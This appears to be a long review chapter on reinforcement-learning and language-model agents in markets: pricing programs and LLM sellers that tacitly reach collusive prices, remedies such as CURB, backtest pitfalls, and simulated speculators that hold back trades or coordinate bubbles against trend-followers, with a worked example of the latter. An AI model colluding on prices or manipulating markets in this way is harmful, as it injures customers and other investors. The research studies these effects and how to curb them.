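### Whose objective?

A critic can object that this brings back the fixed reward, which having several self-interested agents had seemed to rule out. The fishery again has one number to maximise, now the planner's weighted sum, and Danassis and colleagues leave the choice of weights to the designer. The limits of weighted sums apply to the planner too, and people who disagree about the goal will also disagree about the weights.

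The objection is weaker against smooth markets, where the designer fixes how agents exchange rewards but not what they should achieve. It is also weak against Chang and colleagues' auctions, because one owner legitimately sets the goal for every agent. It is strongest against a planner among independent firms and customers, who may never have agreed to its goal.

Leaving the market alone does not avoid a choice of objective, however. In the fishery, the equilibrium allocation is itself the solution to a maximisation problem:

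$$\max\;\sum_b \beta_b\,\log u_b ,$$

where $\beta_b$ is buyer $b$'s budget and $u_b$ is the benefit that buyer gets from the fish. A buyer with twice the money counts twice as much, and next year's fish do not count at all. Few people would choose those weights if somebody asked them to write down a goal for a fishery.

Choosing a planner's weights openly lets people see who would lose out. The table shows that a planner working only for buyers would cost harvesters almost three quarters of their income, so readers can argue for different weights before anyone uses it. A seller that shapes its rivals' learning also steers the market towards an outcome it has chosen, but it has no reason to disclose that outcome.

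## Experiments with learning sellers

Pricing programs can reach high prices even when none is designed to influence what the others learn. Economists have shown this in thousands of simulated markets, but they disagree about why it happens and whether it happens outside simulations.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They put two Q-learning programs in the market with logit demand described earlier, where competing sellers charge 1.473 and sellers who maximise joint profit charge 1.925. Each program chose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The state was the two sellers' prices from the previous period, so each program's table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. The learning rate was 0.15 and the discount factor 0.95. The share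 of prices chosen at random started high and gradually fell to zero. The programs had no information about demand and couldn't communicate.

Because each program's rival was also learning, prices were not guaranteed to settle. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market, and ran each one until behaviour had been stable for 100,000 periods. Sessions typically lasted hundreds of thousands of periods. Prices ended well above the competitive level and somewhat below the joint monopoly price.

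The profit gain measures the result on a scale where 0 is the profit in the one-period Nash equilibrium and 1 is the joint monopoly profit. The average was 0.85, which corresponds to a price of about 1.77 if both sellers charge the same price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, each trained for 2 million periods. The average price was about 1.775, or 0.67 on the collusion index, the equivalent scale for prices. This agrees with the profit gain of 0.85, because two sellers who both charge 1.775 earn 0.322 each, a profit gain of 0.87. Profit changes little near its peak, so the last third of the rise in price adds only about an eighth of the extra profit.

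High prices also appeared when the sellers' costs or demand differed and when demand was uncertain. Prices fell as the number of sellers rose, but Calvano and colleagues still found substantial collusion with three or four.

### Why prices end up high

Calvano and colleagues attribute the high prices to strategy. Their programs store the last prices and are trained to value future profit, so they can learn that a price cut today will bring a price cut from the rival tomorrow. The audits described later test whether the trained programs behave this way.

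In 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak studied Q-learning sellers that choose how much to produce, where producing less raises the price. Sellers that remembered the past and gave weight to future profits held back production, but sellers that did neither held back even more. A seller without memory cannot punish a rival for producing more, so the result gives a reason to doubt that learning sellers need the threat of punishment to keep prices high.

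John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested another explanation in 2022 by changing what each program learned from a sale. Banchio and Mantegazza describe the set-up in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Two sellers of identical goods, each with a cost of 2, chose among 100 prices up to 10, and the cheaper one served every customer. The programs optimized only for current profit. In one version, each program updated only its estimate for the price it had charged, and prices stayed above the competitive level. In the other, each program updated its estimates for all 100 prices, using what each price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and prices fell to the competitive level.

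Banchio and Mantegazza use a smaller market to explain the difference. Two sellers with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2, and total demand is 3 minus the lower price. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625, and if both charge 2, each earns 1. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing, so 0.5 is the better price whatever the rival charges.

Suppose both programs start by estimating that a price of 0.5 earns 1.2 and a price of 2 earns 0.9. They always charge the price with the higher estimate, and update only that estimate. Both begin at 0.5, and their estimate for it falls from 1.2 towards 0.625. Once it drops below 0.9, both switch to 2, earn 1 each and stay there forever. They have never charged different prices, so neither has learned that charging 0.5 against a rival at 2 earns 1.25. Programs that updated both estimates would learn this while charging 2, and would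 switch to 0.5. They would then stay at 0.5, because charging 2 against a rival at 0.5 earns nothing.

These programs stay at the high price because they make the same mistake at the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling and argue that it can happen even when programs experiment at random and independently of each other. They demonstrate it with an investment game. Two players each have $2 and choose whether to keep it or put it in a shared pool, which grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. With $g = 1.8$, each gets 3.6 if both invest and 2 if both keep their money. If only one invests, that player gets 1.8 and the other gets 3.8, so each player does better by keeping the money, whatever the other does.

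The experiment consisted of 100 simulations of 100,000 rounds for each of 11 values of $g$. The programs had no memory of past rounds and acted at random 10% of the time. They settled on keeping their money only when $g$ was low. At higher values they usually invested, with short periods of keeping their money.

Suppose $g = 1.8$ and both programs are investing. When one happens to keep its money, it gets 3.8 instead of 3.6, and after this happens enough times it switches to keeping. The other program's return from investing then drops to 1.8, so it soon switches too. Both now get 2, and their estimates for keeping fall quickly. They seldom invest any more, so their estimates for investing hardly change and still reflect the time when both invested. Both programs therefore return to investing before they learn how little it returns when the other program keeps its money.

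More experimentation breaks this cycle. If the two programs start with the same estimates and learn in very small steps, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cooperative outcome disappears once the share of random choices reaches

$$\varepsilon(g) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

This is 18% for $g = 1.2$ and 67% for $g = 1.8$, far more than the 10% or less that researchers normally use. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin also argued in 2023 that seemingly collusive prices can come from too little exploration.

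The problem is that a program learns faster about actions it takes often. Updating its estimate for every action in every round solves this but requires knowing what the other actions would have earned. A program can instead divide each update by the probability of the action it took, as the shop that saw only its own sales did in the discussion of regret. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that with either method, programs that keep exploring learn the dominant action when there is one.

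Coupling also occurred in a larger problem. Two advertisers used Q-learning to choose which of three keywords to bid on, so each had eight options. Bidding on all three was always best for the individual advertiser, and when both did it, each earned an average of 0.3 a round. But in 18 of 50 simulations, each advertiser stayed out of the auction for the keyword most closely tied to the other's brand, and they earned 0.6 each.

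Too little experimentation also affects the sellers described earlier who ignore their rivals' prices when they estimate demand. Wu and Zeevi prove that chance then determines where prices settle in each run. If sellers can choose whether to include rivals' prices in their estimates, the only strict equilibrium without randomising is for all of them to include those prices. Prices then converge to the competitive level. But these sellers maximise only the next period's revenue, so the result doesn't rule out the strategies that Calvano and colleagues describe.

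The main disagreement is about what a seller charging a high price has learned about undercutting. On the strategic account, it has correctly learned that its rival will respond. On the other accounts, it underestimates the gain from undercutting a rival whose price stays the same, because it has too little relevant experience. Each account may be right for some programs. Future punishment cannot deter programs that have no memory or maximize only current profit, so their high prices need one of the other explanations.

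### Petrol stations and online shops

The most direct field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied in a 2024 paper. They found that profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing software, but did not change significantly at stations that adopted it alone, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026). This makes it less likely that the software raised margins simply by helping stations understand their customers better, since that should also help a sole adopter. The rise was gradual and took about two years.

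However, Assad and colleagues could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. The slow rise may also partly reflect learning by the station managers, since Frick notes that earlier research found a similar timescale when people learned to collude.

Other field studies suggest that software can raise prices without learning anything. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found in 2023 that when some online sellers can change prices faster than others, prices rise for all of them. Leon Musolff reported in 2022 that repricing patterns on Amazon were consistent with tacit collusion, or collusion without an agreement. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of vendors had automated their prices by 2015. But older pricing programs mostly followed fixed rules,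 so evidence about pricing software may not apply to reinforcement learning.

### A million periods

Critics object that simulated sellers learn far too slowly for their results to apply to real markets. Frick illustrates this with the German stations, which changed prices about once an hour on average. At that rate, the roughly one million periods that Calvano and colleagues' programs needed would take about 114 years.

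Q-learning is slow because it updates one entry at a time. Visiting each of the 3,375 entries 20 times would take 67,500 periods even if a program always chose its price at random. Two programs also cannot learn to sustain high prices while they both choose at random, because a rival that prices at random doesn't react to anything. They need many more periods in which they mostly use what they have learned.

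Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that prices start to rise long before learning is complete. They also suggest that more advanced programs might learn faster. Frick tested this with soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network estimates the value of each price and another chooses prices. The profit observed at one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices, and the program learns where it still needs to experiment.

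These programs could reach a collusive outcome in about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years at one price an hour. In 36% of the cases Frick tested, prices stayed high and a one-period price cut did not raise profit. When a cut did raise profit, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent. His results also cast doubt on the idea that sellers collude only because they update their estimate for one price at a time. But the programs learned only from profits they had earned, so they could still underestimate the profit from prices they had rarely tried.

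Frick also had to make the sellers maximise their long-run average profit rather than their discounted profit. With a discount factor of 0.95 an hour, a profit 24 hours away would count for only 29% as much as the same profit now, which no real company would accept.

A company could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation, but the program would then face a rival it had not trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from separate sessions and let them keep learning, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered only partly, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put the recovery time at tens of thousands of periods, which is still years at one price an hour. Frick's result considerably weakens the objection that learning takes too long, but his market has only two sellers and constant demand, and most real markets would change a good deal in six years.

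### Language models as sellers

A language model starts with some knowledge of pricing because its training data included a great deal of writing about business. Its parameters stay fixed while it sells, so it adapts only through its prompt, which contains recent prices and profits and any notes it wrote earlier.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 run both sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Lee reports in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) that the sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating, and that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. Concerns about price wars often appeared in the models' notes, though a model's stated reasons may not be what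 determines its price.

In these experiments one model ran every seller, but competing shops may buy software built on different models. Lee therefore tested markets with four sellers and up to four models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each was from its provider's cheapest tier and ran at the lowest available reasoning level.

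Each seller had its cost, the number of sellers and the range of allowed prices, but not the demand formula. Every period it received a record of the last 20 rounds and two short notes it had written to itself. With four sellers, the one-period Nash price is 1.33 and the joint monopoly price is 2.05. Collusion is harder to sustain than with two sellers, because a seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 raises that period's profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods and the number of runs in which prices had settled by then.

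| Models running the four sellers | Price | Collusion index | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 16 |
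| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 1.01 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.30 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 5 |

A low profit gain can also result from high prices. The GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition because they charged too much. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and many customers bought nothing. Their notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices.

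Gemini sellers sometimes made a similar mistake. All of them opened at exactly 3.00, and in 4 of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, the price settled there. Each seller earned 0.034 a period, less than half the competitive profit, while the models' notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium. By the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.50 would have earned 0.44 in that period, about 13 times as much. This hardly counts as successful collusion, since every seller would have earned more at the joint monopoly price.

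Mixing models did not significantly change profits on average. The mean profit gain was 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model markets. Lee argues that the particular models in the mix matter more. Gemini starts at a higher price than Claude, 3.00 against 2.50, and both seldom change their prices after about 30 periods, so prices tend to settle higher in a market that includes Gemini. Results from the markets that paired Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek fit this explanation, but the evidence is weak. The main test showed no significant effect in any of the seven mixed markets after correction for multiple testing. A second test did show a significant effect in the market with one seller of each model, where profits were lower than the single-model average.

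The sellers who raised prices gained less than their rivals. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, so DeepSeek had a profit gain of 0.87 and Gemini only 0.59. The price gap lasted because, once the market had settled, a Gemini seller lowered its price after only 22% of new undercuts. Economists call this pattern price leadership, and their theory also predicts that followers earn more than the leader.

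Lee also writes that two GPT sellers are enough to keep any market from settling. This is slightly too strong, since 6 of the 60 runs with two GPT sellers settled, but far fewer settled than in two-model markets without GPT, where 50 of 60 did.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) also found that the result depends on which models are in the market. In some markets with three sellers and two kinds of agent, prices ended at 0.112 to 0.118, close to the Nash price. Three identical agents kept the price at 0.26, and four held it at the maximum of 0.36. These were single runs, so they do not show that a fourth seller raises prices, but they are a reason not to assume that more sellers always lower them.

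The objection about slow learning largely doesn't apply to language models. Most of Lee's markets without GPT settled within about 30 periods. The price level then depends on default behaviors, such as a fixed opening price, that a provider could change in its next release.

### Remedies in simulation

The best remedy depends on why prices are high. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, assume that sellers keep prices high by punishing those who undercut. Their method, CURB, reduces a seller's reward when its pricing depends on whether its rival has just undercut:

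$$r' = r - \lambda \cdot \tfrac12 \sum_p \big|\pi(p \mid \text{undercut}) - \pi(p \mid \text{no undercut})\big|.$$

Here $r$ is the seller's profit and $\pi(p \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that it charges $p$ in each case. In practice, a rival's price counts as an undercut if it is below the median of recent prices. Half the sum is 0 for a seller that ignores undercutting and 1 for one whose prices after an undercut never overlap with its usual prices. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the latter loses 0.2 a period, more than half of the 0.337 it would earn at the joint monopoly price.

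Sivachandran and Paleja prove that for two sellers, a large enough $\lambda$ rules out equilibria that rely on punishment. But each seller could still charge 1.925 whatever the other did. CURB therefore also gives each program invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival, earns the calculated profit and is not punished.

In Calvano and colleagues' market, the average profit gain was 0.88 without the method and 0.003 with $\lambda = 0.2$. A $\lambda$ of 0.05 had almost no effect. The penalty alone only partly lowered prices, and the invented experiences alone had very little effect. The full method also worked with three sellers when $\lambda$ was 0.5, in a market where sellers choose quantities, and with deep Q-networks.

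This success doesn't prove that punishment kept prices high. A program learns from the invented experiences what undercutting would earn. Asker and colleagues' sellers lacked much the same information when they updated only their estimate for the price they had charged. The penalty is always zero for a seller with no memory, so it could not prevent spontaneous coupling.

Sivachandran and Paleja also tested a rule that Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest had proposed for online platforms. The rule uses current prices to decide which seller customers see. Programs trained under it had a profit gain of only 0.07 when they later competed without it, though one seller charged 1.45 on average and the other 1.72. A version that also considers past prices lowered the gain to 0.04. This comparison puts the platform rules at a disadvantage, because a real platform would keep applying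 them.

A seller has little reason to adopt CURB. In the simulations it cut profits by about 31%, so a regulator or a software provider would probably have to require it.

Banchio and Mantegazza propose that the auction operator tell each bidding program, after every round, what its other possible bids would have earned. Google already does something similar in its display advertising auctions by telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. The proposal relies less on goodwill, because a bidder can use the information to raise its own profit. But the guarantee covers only programs that do not react to past play. Revealing every bid might also help bidders collude, so Banchio and Mantegazza work out the least information each program needs to learn its best bid.

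## Experiments with learning traders

A trading firm can train a program on years of recorded prices, so the program doesn't need to learn slowly in a live market as a pricing program would. The program steps through the record, decides at each point what to buy or sell, and earns the profit it would have made at the recorded prices. Traders call this kind of test a backtest. Its weakness is that the program's trades don't change the recorded prices, whereas trades in a real market move prices.

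### Prices that do not react

Suppose a share cost £100.00 at ten o'clock and £100.10 five minutes later. In a backtest, a program that buys 10,000 shares at the first price and sells them at the second makes £1,000, and a larger order always makes more. In a real market, only some of those shares are on offer at £100.00, and the program must pay more for the rest. Suppose that buying or selling 1,000 shares moves the price by one penny, and that the effect of the purchase wears off before the sale.

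| Shares | Profit in the backtest | Average price paid | Average price received | Profit with price impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | £500 | £100.025 | £100.075 | £250 |
| 10,000 | £1,000 | £100.05 | £100.05 | £0 |
| 20,000 | £2,000 | £100.10 | £100.00 | −£2,000 |

The best order is 5,000 shares. A program that learned from the record alone would place the largest order it could, and lose money.

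In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem performative prediction, where putting a model to use changes the data that the model is about. Write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, and $r(z,\theta)$ for the reward it earns on data $z$. A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, while an optimal model earns the most once its effect on the data counts too:

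$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[r(z,\theta)\big], \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[r(z,\theta)\big].$$

In the example, $\theta$ is the order size and the data are the average prices paid and received. At 5,000 shares, these prices leave a margin of 5p a share. A firm that retrains its program on these prices as if they were fixed will conclude that it should buy more. It will keep increasing the order until it reaches the stable point at 10,000 shares, where the margin disappears and the firm earns nothing.

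Retraining may also fail to settle. Suppose a share would rise by £1 tomorrow if the firm stayed out of the market, and for every £1 of rise it predicts, the firm buys enough today to reduce tomorrow's rise by 50p. The first prediction, from old data, is £1. Repeated retraining then gives predictions of 50p, 75p and 63p, approaching 67p. If the firm's buying reduced the rise by £1.20 for every £1 predicted, the predictions would be £1, −£0.20, £1.24 and −£0.49, with ever wider swings. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the objective has enough curvature.

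### What backtests leave out

Apart from price impact, a backtest can also mislead when the trader is a language model, because a model trained on text written in 2024 may already have learned how a share did in 2023. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, checked 18 papers on language-model traders against six requirements. For each requirement, the table leaves out papers to which it doesn't apply.

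| Requirement | Papers it applies to | Fully documented | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program used only information available at the time | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| The dates of the model's training data rule out knowledge of the outcomes | 16 | 0 | 11 |
| The choice of assets did not depend on later events | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| The returns include trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| The paper accounts for choosing among versions and repeats its runs | 16 | 0 | 1 |
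| There are separate results for at least two market periods | 14 | 6 | 2 |

In their text, Xu and colleagues count only four papers that met the last requirement, but their detailed ratings show six.

Choosing the best of several versions of a program can easily make it look profitable when it isn't. For example, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 versions. If none has any skill, and their measured Sharpe ratios vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of the 12 will still have a ratio of about 0.8 on average. FinMem, one of the reviewed systems, used the attitude to risk that had earned the highest return during the test itself. In a reproduction of another system, TradingAgents, costs reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

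Xu and colleagues picked the papers by hand and judged what each one reports, so their counts don't show how common these gaps are elsewhere or how much they inflate returns. A paper could also meet all six requirements and still contain little evidence of how the market responds to orders, which is needed to assess price impact.

### Training for the worst case

A firm can allow for price impact while still training on recorded data. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, train a program to do as well as possible under the least favourable price movements in a chosen set:

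$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u\in U}\ V^{\pi}_{u}.$$

Here $u$ is a change to the transition probabilities estimated from the record, $U$ is the set of changes to guard against, and $V^{\pi}_{u}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ after the change.

Most earlier methods use a set that treats all directions alike, which can make a program too cautious. Suppose the record gives a share a 60% chance of rising by £1 after the program buys it and a 40% chance of falling by £1, for an average gain of 20p. If the set allows the chance of a rise to be 15 percentage points higher or lower, the worst case is an average loss of 10p, and the program doesn't buy. But buying pushes prices up, so the program rejects the trade to avoid a fall that its own order would not cause.

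Ma and Huang use a set shaped like an ellipse instead. It contains every change whose distances to several chosen points add up to no more than a fixed limit. If one point is "no change" and another is the typical effect of an order, the set stretches toward that effect. For some of these sets, they derive a formula for the worst case, so the program doesn't have to search for it at every step.

They trained programs on a year of data without price impact and tested them on the second half of 2022 with simulated impact. The table gives Sharpe ratios. Momentum is the rule of buying what has recently risen, and SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index.

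| Method | Meta | Microsoft | SPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | −0.95 | 1.10 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.74 | −1.75 | −1.64 |
| Worst case, symmetric set | −0.28 | −0.82 | 0.17 |
| Worst case, elliptic set | 2.48 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

Ma and Huang write that the elliptic set consistently achieves the highest ratio, but momentum did slightly better on SPY. The test was also small, covering only six months and three assets. Still, the elliptic set beat the other two learning methods every time, which is good evidence that the direction of price impact matters. The remedy is only partial because the set $U$ never changes. It prepares a program for prices that move against its orders, but not for rivals who learn to recognise those orders and trade ahead of them.

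### Markets in which the other traders learn

Researchers simulate the whole market to include rivals who respond. Most stock exchanges keep a limit order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. The mid price is halfway between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. A market maker offers to buy and sell at the same time and tries to profit from the difference between its two prices.

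The simplest simulated traders hardly adapt. A zero-intelligence trader demands a profit chosen at random from a set range. Wright and Wellman (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, measured how much such traders lose by using such a simple strategy. Their market had 16 traders and a market maker. They first looked for a Nash equilibrium among ten versions of the strategy. In one equilibrium, every trader demanded a profit of 380 to 420 but accepted half its target if that was available immediately.

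They then trained one Q-learning program while the others kept to this strategy. Its inputs included the profit from trading at once and how favourable recent prices had been, and it chose one of the ten versions each time it traded. It earned 468.1 a game, only 1.4% more than the 461.8 that traders earned in equilibrium. Switching to any of several of the ten versions would have reduced a trader's profit by more than the program gained. When Wright and Wellman took away the other traders' option of accepting less for an immediate trade, the learner's average advantage rose to 10.9, so this option provided much of the benefit of adapting.

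This result supports using well-calibrated simple traders as an ordinary market crowd. But only one trader was learning, and it might have earned more with a better learning method. A fixed crowd also cannot show how traders would adapt to a new rule or competitor.

In *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations* (Vadori, Ardon and colleagues, 2022), both dealers and customers learn. In an over-the-counter market, such as the one for foreign currency, traders deal privately instead of through a central exchange. Dealers quote prices at which they will buy and sell, and customers trade with the dealers they are connected to. No agent can see the others' connections or the prices of their deals. A dealer's reward combines profit, a penalty for risk and its share of customers' trade, while a customer's combines profit with a target amount to trade.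 The weights on these terms differ between agents. Dealers share one neural network that takes each dealer's characteristics as an input, so one training run produces a range of behaviour.

Dealers in this market learned two ways to get rid of unwanted inventory. Suppose a dealer normally buys euros at $1.0999 and sells them at $1.1001. If it has too many, it can skew its prices by lowering them to $1.0998 and $1.1000, which attracts buyers and discourages sellers. It can also sell its surplus on an exchange, which is a form of hedging. How dealers learned to balance skewing and hedging depended on their incentives.

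To make the simulation realistic, Vadori and colleagues trained another program to adjust the mix of agents until the market matched known facts. The program found a mix that reproduced a published HSBC curve of how much euro–dollar business one dealer wins at different prices. This shows that the model is flexible enough to fit the curve, but not that it can predict data it wasn't fitted to.

A simulator can also mix learning agents with recorded orders. Mohl, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *JaxMARL-HFT*, replay a year of orders for Amazon shares, with 100 recorded messages at each step alongside the agents' own orders. Running everything on graphics processors made training up to 240 times faster than in comparable systems. In their main experiment, two agents with separate networks learned at the same time:

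- The market maker saw figures such as its current holdings and, in one version, chose among eight options, including not trading. Its best-performing reward counted gains from buying below and selling above the average mid price, plus changes in the value of its holdings. It gave rises in that value less weight than falls, and subtracted a penalty for large holdings.
- The execution agent had to buy or sell 600 shares within 64 steps. It chose the price level and size of each order. Its reward depended on the prices it got, with a penalty for any shares left over.

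The market maker learned to trade very rarely. It lost about 0.2 ticks on average (a tick is the smallest step in price), which was less than a standard market-making formula lost, but a market maker that never traded would have lost nothing. Mohl and colleagues suggest that cancelling the agent's old orders at every step put it at a disadvantage, because an exchange fills earlier orders at the same price first. The execution agent cut its costs by up to a fifth of a tick on average compared with spreading the order evenly over time, though it did worse against the trained market maker than against the formula.

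The recorded orders make this market look realistic, but the people who placed them never saw the agents' orders, so most of the market still doesn't react to them. Mohl and colleagues leave it to future work to remove the recorded orders and examine the prices the agents produce by themselves.

In *Emergence from Emergence*, Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues (2025) simulate a market without using recorded orders. Their traders differ in how much they dislike risk, how patient they are, and how accurately they can see the share's underlying value. Each trader observes 11 numbers describing its holdings, recent prices, waiting orders, its own three traits and a noisy estimate of the underlying value. It then chooses how much to buy or sell and at what price. Its reward rises with wealth and falls with risk. The reward also includes penalties for going into debt, for a market with few or lopsided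 orders, and for prices that stay away from the underlying value.

Although all traders used the same neural network, they learned different roles. Impatient traders accepted worse prices to trade at once. Traders who disliked risk sold more when prices became volatile, and badly informed traders earned less. When the researchers gave all traders the same attitude to risk, average total utility fell from 1,017 to 847.

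The researchers compared simulated prices with real ones on four statistical patterns. Kurtosis is high when extreme price moves are common, and the tail exponent describes how quickly the chance of a move falls as its size grows. The decay rate shows how fast calm and turbulent periods fade, and a value between 0 and 1 means they fade slowly. The last row shows how closely trading volume follows the size of price moves. The final column shows results for an older type of trader that switches between two fixed rules, depending on which has recently given better predictions.

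| Pattern | Real data | Learning traders, varied traits | Learning traders, same traits | Rule-switching traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 7.79 | 8.65 | 12.89 | 10.38 |
| Tail exponent | 2.96 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 2.82 |
| Decay rate | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Volume and size of moves | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The traders with varied traits also came closest to real data on a separate measure of distance. This is a weak test, because Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the mix of traits to reduce that distance, but they tuned the older models in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer. They also report that traders collectively learned to keep prices near the underlying value, but the reward already penalises traders when prices stray. The roles traders took up are more interesting, because no term in the reward describes them.

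### Speculators who hold back

Learning traders can also reach outcomes that benefit them but harm the market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, study speculators with private information about an asset's value. A speculator profits from this information by trading, but its orders move the price and so reveal the information.

Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth 12 more than its current price. Each lot they buy raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price. In the Nash equilibrium, each buys 4 lots, the price rises by 8, and each makes 4 × 4 = 16. If each buys only 3, the price rises by 6 and each makes 3 × 6 = 18, but either could then make 20.25 by buying 4.5 instead. They face the same dilemma as the two sellers, except that they collude by trading less. Their collusion hurts other investors, because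 the price moves only half the way to the true value instead of two thirds.

Dou and colleagues worked out in theory when speculators could collude, then replaced the speculators with reinforcement learning programs. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing on anything. They did this through two separate mechanisms, which depend on how much random trading by others disturbs the price.

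When there is little random trading, the programs can use the price to detect cheating. If one speculator buys 4.5 lots instead of 3, the price rises by 7.5 instead of 6, and the other can respond by trading aggressively in later periods. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. It works like the sellers' punishments, although neither speculator sees the other's orders. If random trades often move the price by 10, the other speculator can learn almost nothing from a difference of 1.5, and the threat fails.

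When there is a lot of random trading, a learning error keeps the programs cautious. Suppose random trades push the price up or down by 10 with equal chance, and one speculator always buys 3 lots. The other tries 3 lots and 4.5 lots once each, and the price happens to go up by 10 both times, so it loses 12 on the smaller order and 24.75 on the larger one. It then chooses 3 lots, finds over time that they earn 18 on average, and never discovers that 4.5 lots earn 20.25. Lucky results don't cause a lasting error, because the program repeats an order that seems profitable and so corrects its estimate. Goldstein (2026) calls the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". He told Fortune (2025) that under both mechanisms the programs stop acting aggressively, and "in the long run, it's good for them".

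When the programs collude, prices contain less information and the market becomes less liquid, meaning it is harder to trade without moving the price. The second mechanism, in which programs merely avoid large orders, looks easier to disrupt. A new speculator who tests large orders often enough would find them profitable, just as a seller gains by experimenting more than its rivals. Programs using a price-trigger strategy could punish that speculator, but programs that had only learned to avoid large orders could not.

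### Planning and bubbles

More recent work by the same group studies programs that plan ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes planning as pursuing long-term goals by anticipating the effects of current actions. Goldstein says that in the group's simulations, such programs learn to buy aggressively together, creating a bubble, and then to sell together, causing a crash. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) identifies the victims as positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

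Speculators can make more money by coordinating. Suppose a share trades at its true value of 100, each lot bought or sold moves the price by 1, and trend-followers buy 1.5 lots for every 1 that the price has risen. Two speculators buy 2 lots each at an average of 102, which takes the price to 104. The trend-followers then buy 6 lots at an average of 107, which pushes the price to 110. The speculators sell their 4 lots at an average of 108 and make 12 each. A speculator who did this alone with 2 lots would make only 6.

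The speculators' joint profit here is 1.5 times the square of the number of lots they buy. It would be zero if nobody followed the trend, so all of it comes from the trend followers' reactions. A program that trains on recorded prices can't learn this manipulation, because recorded prices don't react to the program's trades. Making a simulator more realistic by adding such reactions therefore also gives programs more to exploit.

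But the scheme has weaknesses. A speculator who sells before its partner makes 14 and leaves the partner 10, so each has a reason to sell early. Trend-followers who keep losing money may also change their strategy or run out of funds, so how long such bubbles could last in practice depends on how quickly new trend-followers replace the old ones.

### From a simulator to a real market

In these simulations, programs learned to hold back or to create bubbles under specific conditions. We can't infer from this how often real markets meet those conditions, because that depends on which learning methods firms use, how long their programs train and how much random trading surrounds them. Finding out whether real traders collude requires order data, which a later section discusses.

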